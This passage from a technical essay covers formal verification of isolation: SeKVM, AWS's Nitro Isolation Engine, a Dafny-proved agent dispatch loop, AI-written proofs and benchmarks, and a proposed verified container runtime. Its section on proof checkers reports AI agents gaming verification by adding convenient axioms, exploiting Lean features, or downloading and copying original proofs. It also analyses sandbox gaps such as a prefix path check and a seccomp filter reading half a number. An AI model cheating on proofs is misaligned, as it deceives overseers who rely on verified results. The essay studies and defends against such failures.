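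Researchers at Columbia University avoided most of this work by changing KVM. Their paper, *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021), describes SeKVM, a version of KVM split into two parts. A small core, KCore, protects the virtual machines' data, while KServ contains Linux and nearly all of KVM's features. Their approach, microverification, is based on the idea that small changes to an existing system can make its most important properties far easier to prove.

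Arm processors have a privilege level designed for hypervisors. Only KCore runs at this level, while KServ and the virtual machines run below it. KServ still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, and it emulates their devices. But it must request any change to a virtual machine's memory or registers from KCore, which can reject the request.

KCore's main tool is a second set of page tables. A guest kernel has its own tables, which translate a program's addresses into what the guest believes to be physical memory. The processor then applies a second table, which only KCore can change, to find the real location. Let $M_v$ be the set of real memory pages that the second table makes available to virtual machine $v$. Leaving aside pages that guests share on purpose, KCore must maintain

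$$v \neq w\ \Rightarrow\ M_v \cap M_w = \varnothing.$$

KServ's pages need the same separation. Another such table restricts which memory a device can read and write directly, since the device could otherwise bypass the processor's checks.

Each processor core keeps recent address translations in its own cache, which creates another race. When KCore takes a page away from a virtual machine, it has to remove the entry from the page table and clear the cached copy. If it clears the cache first, the core may reload the old entry before KCore removes it, and the virtual machine keeps its access. A proof that treated memory as a simple array would miss this race, so the companion paper by Li, Li and colleagues, *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor*, models the page tables and caches of a multicore machine.

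Reasoning about so much detail throughout the code would be unmanageable, so the researchers divided KCore into 34 layers. The lowest layers use the detailed hardware model and the higher ones use simpler models. For each layer, they proved in the Coq proof assistant that the code refines its specification. Ordinary refinement can hide a leak, as with the program described earlier that always outputs the secret bit, so they used layers that preserve security as well as behaviour. This let them prove noninterference for the simple model at the top and conclude that it also holds for the code.

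### What SeKVM's theorems promise

SeKVM's confidentiality theorem means that neither KServ nor another virtual machine can learn a virtual machine's private data, and its integrity theorem that neither can change that data. Both hold even if an attacker controls KServ.

Virtual machines must release some data, for example when they send a network packet. Strict noninterference would count every packet as a leak. In the model, the researchers replace this data with values from an outside source, called a data oracle. The released values no longer depend on the virtual machine's memory, so the theorem permits intended releases while still ruling out all others.

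According to Reid, in *A secure and formally verified Linux KVM hypervisor*, the threat model behind the theorems assumes that virtual machines don't deliberately reveal their own secrets and that the system is harmless when it starts. Reid takes the second assumption to mean that the start-up process is not verified. The proof also assumes the hardware can be trusted and does not address timing leaks. Neither theorem guarantees that a virtual machine will run at all, since KServ controls scheduling.

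SeKVM's theorems protect the data inside virtual machines, but not the data an agent platform keeps in KServ, which might include access keys and source code. If a script takes over its guest kernel and then exploits a flaw in KServ's device emulation, it can read those secrets, though it still can't read another customer's virtual machine. An operator who wants the theorems to cover these secrets has to move them into a virtual machine too.

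KCore has 3,800 lines of code, plus a cryptographic library that the researchers verified separately. Reid puts the specifications and proofs at 32,700 lines and the effort at two person-years. Li and colleagues report only a modest slowdown on real applications compared with unmodified KVM. A follow-up project extended the work to Arm's relaxed memory, in which one core may see another's writes out of order. SysArtifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*, an outside review of that project, confirms that the code and proofs are public and that anyone can recheck the proofs.

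### AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS has since put a similar design into commercial use. Its Nitro Hypervisor keeps customers' virtual machines apart in EC2, its service for renting out computers. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS made the first machines with its Graviton5 processor generally available in June 2026, and all of them run a new component called the Nitro Isolation Engine. Machines with other processors don't have it.

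The older hypervisor combined isolation with device drivers and business logic. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that AWS moved the isolation into the new engine and removed the corresponding privileges from the hypervisor. The hypervisor still controls which virtual machines to create and when to run them. For any operation on a guest's memory or registers, it must send the engine a request, called a hypercall, which the engine checks first. The design follows the separation kernel, an idea John Rushby described in 1981.

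AWS's proof team wrote the engine in µRust, a subset of Rust that omits some features that are hard to reason about. They defined the meaning of each µRust construct in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that seL4's developers also used. They then proved that every function always finishes and meets its contract. For example, a virtual processor that tries to switch itself on is already on, because it could not otherwise make the request. In this case, the contract requires the engine to return an error code and leave everything else unchanged.

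Confidentiality needs a comparison between two states. Write $\sigma_1 \sim_o \sigma_2$ if observer $o$ can't tell the states $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ apart. For every step that the system can take, the team proved a property of the form

$$\sigma_1 \sim_o \sigma_2\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{step}(\sigma_1) \sim_o \mathrm{step}(\sigma_2).$$

Amazon Science gives a small example of a violation. Two machines have the same value in a public register and different values in a private one, so an observer who sees only the public register can't tell them apart. A program then sets the public register to 1 depending on what the private register holds. The public registers now differ, so the observer can infer something about the private ones.

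Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, adds that the property allows for information that a guest is permitted to release. The list of permitted releases therefore determines how strong the theorem is, and a generous list would make it weak. Integrity has a simpler form. If $\mathrm{priv}_v(\sigma)$ is the private state of virtual machine $v$, then an operation on a different machine $w$ must leave it as it was:

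$$w \neq v\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{priv}_v(\mathrm{step}_w(\sigma)) = \mathrm{priv}_v(\sigma).$$

These proofs treat each hypercall as a single step, although many processor cores make hypercalls at the same time. The engine uses locks to keep the hypercalls from interfering with each other. The team proved the locks correct with two other tools, Iris and Verus. A result from one tool doesn't automatically carry over to another, so a reviewer would want to see how the team connected the results.

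### How much of the engine AWS has verified

AWS calls the result the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but the rest of the Nitro Hypervisor and some parts of the engine are unverified. According to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the proof, the operations covered as of 2026 include the main hypercalls for managing virtual machines, guest power management, and some of the code that runs when a guest triggers a memory fault. PCI device management and virtual interrupt management have yet to be verified. These omissions matter because guests interact with the host's hardware through both. The researchers also don't list the engine's start-up code among the verified parts.

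The rest of the hypervisor can reasonably stay unverified if the engine checks every access to a guest. The unverified parts of the engine are a bigger gap, because they run with full privileges and could in principle break the guarantees of the verified code. AWS plans to extend the proofs to all major components of the engine that affect security.

Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, also lists the Rust compiler and the hardware as assumptions. The proof covers µRust as the team defined it in Isabelle, but the servers run machine code that the ordinary compiler produced. The team tested its formal definitions against the real system, much as WaVe's developers fuzzed their model of the operating system.

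AWS deals with timing leaks by limiting what customers share. According to AWS, the hypervisor gives each virtual machine its own processor cores, so no two customers share the caches that belong to a core. This design measure covers only resources inside the core, and many cores share the larger caches and the connection to memory. Firecracker, by contrast, lets operators allocate more processor time to guests than the machine has, and guests that take turns on the same core can observe each other's effects on it.

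The engine also isolates only whole EC2 machines from each other. If a company rents one Graviton5 machine and runs a thousand agent scripts on it in ordinary containers, the engine protects the company from AWS's other customers. But the scripts all share one Linux kernel, and the theorem doesn't cover how well that kernel isolates them. To benefit from the proof, the company would have to run scripts that need to be isolated from each other on separate EC2 machines, which cost more and take longer to start than containers.

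### What outsiders can inspect

Anyone can download SeKVM and check its proofs, but outsiders mostly have to rely on AWS's statements about the Nitro Isolation Engine. In January 2026, according to InfoQ, AWS promised customers access to the engine's code and proofs. When the engine became generally available five months later, Saidi still described that access as a plan and spoke of third parties instead of customers.

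AWS has published AutoCorrode, the library that contains µRust and the team's proof methods. *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (PLDI, 2026) announced a conference tutorial on the proofs. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists an independent assessment by the security company NCC Group and a white paper that is open for public review. The assessment dates from 2023, before AWS announced the engine, so it can't support claims about the proofs.

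Because a computer checks the proof, a reviewer needs to read only the theorem, the definitions it uses and the assumptions. A summary can't convey these, so until AWS publishes them, nobody outside the company can tell whether "private state" includes everything a customer would expect or how long the list of permitted releases is.

### What a full proof costs

The cost of these proofs varies enormously with what the developers tried to prove.

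| Project | Tool | Lines of code | Lines of specification and proof | Proof lines per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, first version | Isabelle/HOL | About 9,000 | About 250,000 | 28 |
| SeKVM's core | Coq | 3,800 | 32,700 | 9 |
| Verus case studies, 2024 | Verus | 6,100 | 31,000 | 5 |
| Hifitime, a Rust time library | Kani | About 9,500 | 1,674, harnesses only | 0.2 |

The seL4 proof length comes from Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*, and the figures for Verus and Hifitime come from Delmas and colleagues. The rows differ in how much they prove, since seL4's proof shows that the kernel does everything its specification requires, while the Hifitime harnesses establish particular facts about particular functions. The choice of tool also matters, because Verus, an automatic verifier for Rust, leaves many small proof steps to a solver. Atmosphere, a small Rust kernel presented at the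 SOSP conference in 2025, also uses Verus, so automatic tools are no longer limited to isolated functions.

seL4's developers verified about 900 lines per person-year and SeKVM's about 1,900. CertiKOS, another verified kernel, took three person-years for 6,500 lines, or about 2,200 per person-year. At these rates, a small team could verify a few thousand lines of carefully chosen code, but nowhere near all of Linux.

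The Nitro proof grew from 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 about six months later, which shows that a proof needs continued work while developers keep adding features to the system. seL4's proof has grown too, partly because each new type of processor needs more work. According to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, the company Proofcraft has finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, having already proved functional correctness and integrity there. Like the others, this proof holds only under a published list of assumptions.

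Checking a finished proof is quick by comparison. Amazon Science reports that Isabelle checked an earlier version of the Nitro proof, about a quarter of a million lines, in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. The engine's developers can therefore recheck the whole proof after every change. If nobody updates a proof, it soon stops describing the program people run, as the flaw in Wasmtime's compiler showed.

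The benefits of verification are harder to measure than the effort it takes. According to Amazon Science, seL4's developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of the kernel. That is impressive for a widely used kernel, but the claim comes from the people who built it and doesn't cover the unverified parts.

### A shared folder in the virtual machine

Every theorem in this section concerns memory, registers or devices, so none of them protects host files that an operator has shared with the guest.

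This is easy to do, because a script often needs files to work on. An operator can attach a virtual disk that holds copies of them, but it is more convenient to share a host directory, which lets the guest change the originals directly. Sharing `/srv/jobs/17` with the Python job from earlier sections lets the script alter one spreadsheet and the other files in that directory, while sharing a developer's home directory lets it read passwords and change programs that the developer will later run on the host. In 2026 a report on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, showed that a virtual machine gives little protection when the host's filesystem is shared into it.

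The hypervisor works correctly in all these cases. The guest accesses only its own memory, and the script reads and writes only objects in $G$, the set that the configuration grants. The fault is that $G$ is too large, and a proof about page tables doesn't cover $G$.

A narrower share leaves another risk, because a program on the host has to open files for the guest, using names the guest supplies, in a directory the guest can change. That program faces the same links and path races as runc and needs the same repairs. The devices listed for Firecracker in 2022 included none for sharing directories, so a guest limited to them has no such program to attack. The operator then has to copy files in and out on a virtual disk.

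## Proofs written by AI: the PocketFlow agent framework

Experts needed years to write the hypervisor proofs in the previous section. Language models can now do some of this work. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) used them to write a specification, a formal model and a proof for PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents. The proof applies one layer above the container runtime, where an agent requests actions.

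### A model that can output anything

A PocketFlow developer arranges an agent's work as a graph of nodes. The framework's dispatch loop runs a node, looks at the action that the node returns and follows the matching edge to the next node. A node can call a language model, so the model's output can determine what the agent does. Moon and Varshney verified the loop for an interface with four kinds of action, under this policy:

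- The agent may read a file only if the file's path is under its workspace directory.
- It may call a tool only if the tool is on an allowlist.
- It may take another step only if it has not reached a fixed limit.

The PocketFlow proof makes no assumptions about how the language model behaves. It is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and declares the model as a method with a return type but no body, so it has to hold for every value of that type. Verification researchers call this technique havoc. Kani's `kani::any()` does much the same for the data that a guest writes to Firecracker's device queues.

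Suppose the allowlist contains only `run_python` and the model outputs a call to `delete_database`. The loop must reject the call, whether it comes from a prompt injection, a mistake or a deliberate plan. A more capable model doesn't weaken the proof, because the set of possible actions stays the same.

### What the boundary can enforce

The framework can enforce a rule at this boundary only if it can check the rule without interpreting the meaning of the model's text. The policy is a condition

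$$\Pi(s, a, e, s')$$

on the state $s$ before a step, the action $a$, the resulting event $e$ and the state $s'$ afterwards. If the loop refuses an action, $e$ is an event with no outside effect. Rules about deleting files, spending money or contacting an address can take this form. A rule that the agent must tell the truth can't.

The proof compares two state machines. The abstract machine $M$ takes only steps that the policy allows, while $I$ models the dispatch loop in detail. Let $\mathcal{R}$ relate the states of the two machines and $\mathcal{Q}$ their events. From any related states $s_M$ and $s_I$, every step of $I$ must have a matching step of $M$ for the same action:

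$$s_I \xrightarrow{a,\,e_I} s_I' \ \Rightarrow\ \exists\, s_M', e_M:\ s_M \xrightarrow{a,\,e_M} s_M' \ \wedge\ (s_M', s_I') \in \mathcal{R}\ \wedge\ (e_M, e_I) \in \mathcal{Q}.$$

Dafny also checks that the starting states match, that $M$ obeys its policy for any actions, and that a step of $I$ obeys the policy whenever the matching step of $M$ does. By induction, the loop then obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. Refinement is enough here because the policy is a safety property, unlike secrecy between users.

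### From an allowed action to a running script

Dafny compiles the verified loop to Python. The theorem applies to this version of the loop, not to PocketFlow's original code. It protects a deployed agent only if every outside effect passes through the loop, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity.

AI-generated code breaks the condition. If the agent calls `run_python` with the spreadsheet script from earlier sections, the loop can check that the tool is on the allowlist, but it can't check the system calls the script then makes, because they don't pass through the loop. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that offering a general shell or eval command "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", which means the agent is only as confined as that command. They recommend running a sandbox underneath.

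The policy may also be weaker than it looks. The theorem treats a path as part of the workspace if it passes the `StartsWith` test. If this is an ordinary text comparison, as the name suggests, a workspace at `/srv/jobs/17` would include `/srv/jobs/170/data.csv` and `/srv/jobs/17/../18/data.csv`, and a link inside the workspace could point to files outside it. The proof would still be valid, because it establishes only that the policy is met. WaVe's policy had separate conditions for links and for `..`.

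### How AI agents wrote the proof

Moon and Varshney built a seven-phase pipeline in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the source code and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification, model and proof. A language model that can see the code may write a specification that only describes what the code already does, including its bugs, so the program would meet the specification without being safe.

To prevent this, the workflow uses an information barrier. The step that writes the safety property receives the interface and a template with ready-made fields such as "files read" and "tools called". It doesn't see the code. A later step sees the code and builds the model but can't change the property. If Dafny rejects the result, a repair step may edit only the proof file.

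With $P$ for the property, $C$ for the code, $R$ for the interface and template, and $\theta$ for the language model's weights, Moon and Varshney express the barrier as zero mutual information:

$$\mathrm{MI}(P; C \mid R, \theta) = 0.$$

The code therefore adds nothing to what the model already had. But PocketFlow is public, and the model may have learned its code in training. The formula doesn't rule this out, because it treats the weights as given.

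Each specification also had to pass three checks. It had to parse and type-check in Dafny. Dafny then had to reject two altered versions of the proof, one with most of its content removed and one in which a language model had inserted a plausible mistake. If Dafny accepted either version, the specification was probably too weak.

The researchers tried the pipeline on two agents in four runs, with and without the barrier. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Every specification passed the gates, and Dafny checked each path through an agent's graph in at most 2.5 seconds.

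For an agent that reads files, the barrier made little difference, and neither specification merely restated the code. The other agent may read only documents on a list, but the template had no field for documents. With the barrier, the language model recorded documents in the field for tool calls, so Dafny's proof was meaningful even though the field's name was misleading. Without the barrier, the model left that field empty at every step, so Dafny proved only that everything in an empty list was allowed.

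Both versions passed all three gates. The barrier therefore helped in one of the two cases, though not by preventing copying, which was its purpose. Even the better version needs a person to confirm that "tool calls" stands for documents.

### An empty specification for a sandbox

The same mistake is easy to make in a specification of file confinement (property 1). This Dafny example should ensure that a container opens only files that its configuration grants:

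```dafny
type Object(==)
datatype State = State(opened: set<Object>, granted: set<Object>)

ghost predicate Confined(s: State) {
  s.opened <= s.granted
}

method OpenFile(s: State, file: Object) returns (t: State)
  requires Confined(s)
  ensures Confined(t)
{
  t := s;    // the new file is missing from t.opened
}
```

`OpenFile` never adds the file to `opened`. If the set starts empty, it stays empty, and an empty set is a subset of any other, so Dafny accepts the method for every file, including the host's password file. If the developer makes `OpenFile` record the file, Dafny rejects the method until the method also refuses files outside `granted`.

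A simple safeguard is to require a proof that `opened` can be non-empty in some reachable state. Moon and Varshney propose a similar check for their template but haven't added it.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) looked for a related problem in simple programming tasks. They reproduced an existing pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7, and Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the pipeline's answers on one standard set of tasks. Of the accepted answers, 94.7 per cent had no postcondition (an `ensures` clause), and only 1.9 per cent had one that mentioned a predicate or function from the specification.

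This doesn't mean that 98 per cent of the specifications were empty. The pipeline's example prompt contained no postcondition, and a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a named predicate. Passing the researchers' check doesn't guarantee a meaningful specification either. `OpenFile` would pass because its postcondition refers to `Confined`, and in the researchers' own pipeline, which enforces the check, 11 to 15 per cent of verified programs still failed hidden tests.

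### Success rates, and what each test required

In vericoding, a model writes both code and a machine-checked proof from a formal specification. The highest success rates come from an easier task, DafnyBench, in which the model receives a finished program and its specification and only has to add the missing proof hints. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 68 per cent in the original study to about 89 per cent when the 2025 vericoding study tested newer models. *AxDafny* (2026) raised it to 92.7 per cent.

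The same system did worse when it had to write whole programs. On 100 problems of medium difficulty, it produced 52 verified solutions, but only 6 of them passed the executable tests. Of the rest, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. Dafny had verified the solutions against their specifications, which evidently didn't require them to be fast.

Other tests use real verification projects. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes 500 theorems from 23 projects written in Lean, a proof assistant. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to write both the code and the proofs for entire repositories. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) removes proofs from six projects verified with Verus, the automatic Rust verifier, and requires agents to rebuild them.

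| Test | What the AI received | What it had to write | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Program and specification | Missing proof hints | 92.7 per cent |
| VeriSoftBench | A theorem and the whole repository | One proof | 34.8 per cent |
| VeriSoftBench, easier version | The same theorem and only the relevant definitions and lemmas | One proof | 41.0 per cent |
| Vero | Specifications and interfaces | Code and every proof | 27 of 43 repositories |
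| SeVerus, hardest level | Rust code and specification | The proof and all supporting lemmas | 52 of 60 targets |

The results in these rows can't be ranked against each other, because both the tasks and the models differ. The best VeriSoftBench results came from Gemini 3 Pro, the Vero result from GPT-5.5, and the SeVerus result from the newer GPT-6 Sol.

Long chains of reasoning are a common obstacle. Given the whole repository, Gemini 3 Pro solved 32.6 per cent of the VeriSoftBench theorems whose dependencies were one to three layers deep, but only 15.6 per cent of those with seven or more layers. In Vero, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3 per cent of individual specifications but often failed to find the invariants shared by the rest.

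SeVerus removes the supporting lemmas, or intermediate results, in stages called levels. GPT-6 Sol reached the final level for 52 of the 60 targets, but Silva and colleagues estimate that it reliably solved only 35 per cent of all levels. Much of this gap comes from one target, which concerns four programs that manage a Kubernetes cluster. That target accounts for 894 of the sample's 2,784 levels, and GPT-6 Sol reliably solved only 23 of them. Without it, the score would be about 50 per cent.

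Another SeVerus target, closer to a container runtime's work, requires a proof that removing an address from a processor's page table removes only that address. GPT-6 Sol reliably solved 62 of the target's 214 levels on a budget of $5 per attempt.

Even this task is much easier than verifying runc, because the researchers supplied a finished specification and a program already known to be provable. Vero's specifications came from people or from language models under human review, and its collection contains almost no concurrent protocols. No AI in these tests had to decide how a path lookup behaves while another process changes the directory.

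### Linux's Binder driver in Lean

*Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes work by the company Runtime Verification on code that was not written to be verified. Android apps communicate with system services through Binder, a part of the kernel. Binder's driver, now in Rust, has to read data that a hostile app may have written.

The company asked Binder's maintainer what would be worth proving. The maintainer suggested proving that no input from an app can make the driver panic (stop with an unrecoverable error) and that the driver's clean-up exactly matches the objects it has translated. Klaus reports a proof of the first property for the deserialiser, the code that turns raw bytes into objects. For every input, the deserialiser returns either a valid object or an error code. The clean-up property has not yet been proved.

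Two tools, Charon and Aeneas, translate the Rust code into Lean. Charon could process the deserialiser without changes, but Aeneas could not translate a union, a piece of memory that a program can read as several different types. The team replaced the union with a 40-byte array and added compile-time checks that its layout matches the kernel's. The theorem therefore applies to a slightly altered program, and it relies on one unproved assumption about the sizes of types.

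The property is also weak, since a deserialiser could satisfy it while rejecting every input or accepting an object it should have refused. A comparable theorem for runc might be that no config.json can crash its parser. That would be useful, but it would not have prevented any of the escapes described in earlier sections.

The company also ran the extraction stage on all of the kernel's Rust, about 92,000 lines. Klaus reports 28 failures, none caused by language features, and traces 27 of them to one missing model of the kernel's shared functions. These results seem to cover only Charon's step, because the four most valuable targets all contain the kind of union that stopped Aeneas.

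Klaus doesn't state how much of the Binder proof AI wrote. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) gives more detail on earlier work on cryptographic code. An AI prover completed two of the six theorems for one function, and the other four remained unproved in the public repository. AI did well at simple arithmetic and at following a program's branches, but people still had to find loop invariants and choose assumptions about outside interfaces. A proof about a container runtime needs many of both, since nearly everything a runtime does depends on the kernel.

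### What a proof checker guarantees

If a checker works correctly, a theorem it accepts follows from the stated definitions and axioms, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. People still have to judge whether the theorem expresses what they want, whether the axioms are true and whether the code in the proof matches the code that runs.

Those judgements are harder when an AI will try any method to get its proof accepted. In Vero, the graders rejected as cheating 14 per cent of GPT-5.5's attempts at the specifications it failed to prove. An agent could cheat, for example, by adding a convenient axiom or by using a Lean feature that makes the compiled program run different code from the code in the proof. In 11 attempts during an early SeVerus trial, GPT-6 Sol downloaded the original project and copied its proofs. The proofs were valid but gave no evidence that the agent could write new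 ones, so the researchers discarded the trial and restricted network access.

A bug in the proof checker could cause it to accept a false theorem. The risk depends on the tool's design. *AlgoVeri* (2026) distinguishes verifiers such as Dafny and Verus, which pass logical formulas to an automatic solver, from interactive provers such as Lean. A mistake in Dafny's translation to formulas or in the solver could make a wrong proof pass. In Lean, a component called the kernel rechecks every completed proof, so a bug in the AI or the search tools can't cause a wrong proof to be accepted unless the kernel also has a bug.

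An AI that submits thousands of attempts may also be more likely than a person to trigger a bug in the proof checker by accident, and nothing would prompt it to flag the result. Rechecking important proofs with an independently written checker would reduce this risk.

A translation error can undermine a proof even if the checker is perfect, because Lean's kernel checks only the Lean code and can't compare it with the original Rust. Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis of Hax, another tool that translates Rust into Lean, which found that some translated code behaves differently from the original. They used Hax only for simple functions where they consider it reliable.

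### Checking effects instead of code

A proof also has to be redone whenever an AI rewrites the program. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) considers device drivers that a possibly hostile model regenerates for each machine. It argues that a proof is not enough for these drivers because it fails silently if its assumptions about the hardware, compiler or running binary are wrong, and a driver's mistakes may be impossible to undo.

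In this design, the generated driver can't act directly. It only proposes commands, and a fixed program called the mediator checks each one against a specification before carrying it out. Suppose the kernel requests a write of eight disk blocks starting at block 100, and the driver proposes starting at block 200. An ordinary permission check would allow this, since block 200 is a legal address. The mediator compares the command with the original request, which it has kept, and rejects it because the block numbers differ. Requiring them to match is the same as requiring property 4, that every write lands on the object named, for disk blocks.

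The approach works only under six conditions:

- The mediator can tell from a single command which operation it belongs to.
- It can see everything that the specification's rules depend on.
- It can group commands by operation and put them in order.
- Every outside effect passes through it.
- The possible results of a command form a known list.
- Making data survive a crash is an explicit command.

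A file system's individual block writes fail the first three of these conditions, because one block write could be part of creating a directory, deleting it or damaging it. Hu and colleagues conclude that the mediator should work at the same level as the operations in the specification. They have not built or measured a mediator. It would have to be correct itself, it would enforce the specification even if the specification were faulty, and a hostile driver could still do nothing.

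The paper lists Moon and Varshney's work among approaches that assume an honest generator. Their proof doesn't make that assumption about the agent, which may return any action. The description better fits the models that wrote the specification, whose mistakes the gates didn't always catch.

For the Python job, a mediator could check whether each write is permitted but not whether it is correct, because nobody has specified what each write should contain. gVisor and seccomp filters already check permission. Mediation is better suited to the runtime's own work, because config.json lists every mount the runtime should make. A mediator could compare each proposed mount with that list if it could identify the right object behind each path.

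## How an OCI runtime could be verified

*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, a 2026 essay by Max von Hippel, sets out a research agenda that includes formally checking sandboxes. It uses "scalable formal oversight" for any attempt to confine AI systems, or audit their work, with formal methods. Von Hippel argues that a useful agent needs a sandbox to act in, so somebody has to check the sandbox too. The essay proposes a contest in which people or agents look for bugs in sandboxes and developers then fix them.

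A contest like this is a form of testing. It can show that a sandbox is broken, but a month without any reported bugs might mean only that nobody looked in the right place. Proving a runtime correct is more ambitious than the project von Hippel describes, though each bug found could help the people writing the specification by revealing a rule they had forgotten.

Nobody appears to have published a proof of runc, crun, youki, gVisor or any of their components, although a small or recent one would be easy to miss. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) also describes the verification of C and C++ sandbox code as "underexplored". The preprint is from a company that develops a verification tool, and it doesn't verify a container runtime either.

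The closest existing system to a verified OCI runtime is CertFC, a verified microcontroller runtime by Zandberg and colleagues. Its interpreter and the checker that inspects each program before it runs total about 500 lines of C. The Coq proof aims to rule out access outside the program's own memory and instructions with undefined behaviour. But CertFC has no mounts, namespaces or file paths, which were involved in most runc escapes.

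### A design in five stages

The design below is a synthesis of methods from earlier sections, not the plan of an existing project.

The work starts with config.json, which needs a formal meaning before anyone can prove that a runtime respects it. A function $\mathcal{M}$ would take a configuration $c$ and the relevant facts about the host, $h$, and return everything the container may have:

$$\mathcal{M}(c,h) = (G, E, \mathrm{Priv}, L, N).$$

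These are the granted objects, environment variables, privileges, resource limits and network endpoints. For the Python job, $G$ includes read and write access to everything under `/srv/jobs/17` because of the `/workspace` entry. A program could compare $N$ with what the operator intended and catch a missing network namespace before any container exists.

This stage is useful even without a proof. Developers could generate thousands of configurations, run each one with runc, crun and youki, and compare the resulting containers with $\mathcal{M}(c,h)$. A mismatch would indicate a bug in a runtime, a mistake in $\mathcal{M}$ or an ambiguity in the OCI specification's wording.

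Next comes a model of the kernel. Its state $\sigma$ contains the directory tree, the mounts, and each process's root, working directory, descriptors and privileges. Each system call becomes a rule for changing that state, and a runtime probably needs rules for a few dozen calls. Other processes must be able to act as well, which WaVe's proof ruled out by assumption. Let $\mathcal{E}(\sigma,\sigma')$ mean that other processes could turn state $\sigma$ into $\sigma'$ between two steps of the runtime. A fact $I$ is stable if they can never make it false:

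$$I(\sigma) \wedge \mathcal{E}(\sigma,\sigma')\ \Rightarrow\ I(\sigma').$$

A proof can carry a fact from one step to the next only if the fact is stable, meaning that no other process can make it false in between. An attacker can replace the file at `/dev/null`, so the proof can't keep assuming that this path leads to the null device. It can keep assuming that descriptor 7 refers to the null device, as long as no other process can alter the runtime's descriptor table. A verifier that enforced this rule would have rejected runc's old code for masking files and for mounting the console.

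To test the model, developers could generate random sequences of mounts, renames and lookups, run them in a disposable virtual machine, and check that the model permits every result the kernel produces. They would have to repeat this for each kernel version the runtime supports. WaVe's developers tested their model in a similar way and found no mistakes, but a model with mounts and namespaces would be larger and more likely to contain mistakes.

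The third stage divides the runtime in two, as SeKVM does with KVM. A small core would hold the host privileges and the only descriptors for host directories. An outer program without those privileges would communicate with the container engine, write logs, and request each operation from the core, such as mounting a particular object at a particular place. The core would refuse any operation that $\mathcal{M}(c,h)$ does not permit. The core would have to read config.json itself, because a faulty outer program could otherwise misreport what the configuration grants.

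Verifying a 4,000-line core would take about two person-years at the rate SeKVM's developers achieved. That estimate leaves out the kernel model and assumes that runc's privileged work can fit into 4,000 lines, which nobody has tried to do.

In the fourth stage, developers verify the core using contracts like WaVe's, which would require each operation to preserve the invariant that every effect so far was permitted. This proof could fully establish that the program inherits no authority (property 2) and that the runtime's own writes preserve host integrity (property 4). For limits on later file access, privileges, resource use and network contact, it could establish only that the container starts in the right state, because the kernel enforces those limits afterwards. Developers should also prove that the core accepts ordinary configurations.

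The compiled core would still need testing. Moon and Varshney ran their compiled loop on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones.

Checking an AI-written proof also requires isolation. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of language models proving mathematical conjectures, notes that Lean can execute arbitrary code while it processes a submitted file. Its pipeline therefore uses separate containers for the agent, the compilation and the final verdict, and the paper lists container isolation among the pipeline's trusted components. A similar pipeline built on runc would be unreliable for checking a proof about runc, because a flaw in runc could let the submitted code tamper with the verdict. Separate virtual machines would avoid this dependence on runc.

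The last stage checks the real state just before the container's program runs. A checker outside the container would read the waiting process's descriptors, working directory, mounts, capabilities and filter, compare them with $\mathcal{M}(c,h)$, and keep the program from starting if anything differed. This could catch a leak that the proof missed because the kernel model was wrong, but it could not undo a write already made to a host file.

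The OCI's separation of "create" from "start" provides a natural pause, but runc still has work to do after it, so the checker would need a later stopping point. *NACRE* (2026), a prototype that protects containers with help from the processor, shows that the change to runc can be small, since its only modification is one registration call before execve.

### A seccomp filter that compares half a number

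The seccomp filter is a good first target because it is short, has no loops and has a precise job. Suppose the engineer wants the Python job to set a file's length only up to 1 gibibyte (GiB), and adds this rule to config.json:

```json
{ "names": ["ftruncate"], "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
  "args": [ { "index": 1, "value": 1073741824,
              "op": "SCMP_CMP_LE" } ] }
```

The rule can't replace a disk quota, since a script can also lengthen a file by writing to it. The rule is still a useful example because the length is a 64-bit number.

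A library translates the rule into a program for BPF, a simple virtual machine inside the kernel. As Wang, Lazar and colleagues, in *Jitk*, explain, BPF has 32-bit registers, and the kernel describes each system call to the filter in a 64-byte record. The call's number is at byte 0, the processor architecture at byte 4, and the six arguments follow from byte 16. The length is the second argument, so it occupies bytes 24 to 31, and BPF has to load it in two halves. Here is a faulty translation:

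```
0: ld  [4]                  ; processor architecture
1: jeq #X86_64, 2, 7
2: ld  [0]                  ; system call number
3: jeq #77, 4, 7            ; 77 is ftruncate
4: ld  [24]                 ; lower half of the length
5: jgt #1073741824, 7, 6    ; more than 1 GiB?
6: ret ALLOW
7: ret ERRNO
```

The two numbers at the end of each test are the lines to go to if the test succeeds and if it fails. The program never loads the upper half of the length.

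| Length requested | Lower 32 bits | Policy | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 MiB | 512 MiB | Allow | Allow |
| 2 GiB | 2 GiB | Refuse | Refuse |
| 4 GiB | 0 | Refuse | Allow |
| 6 GiB | 2 GiB | Refuse | Refuse |

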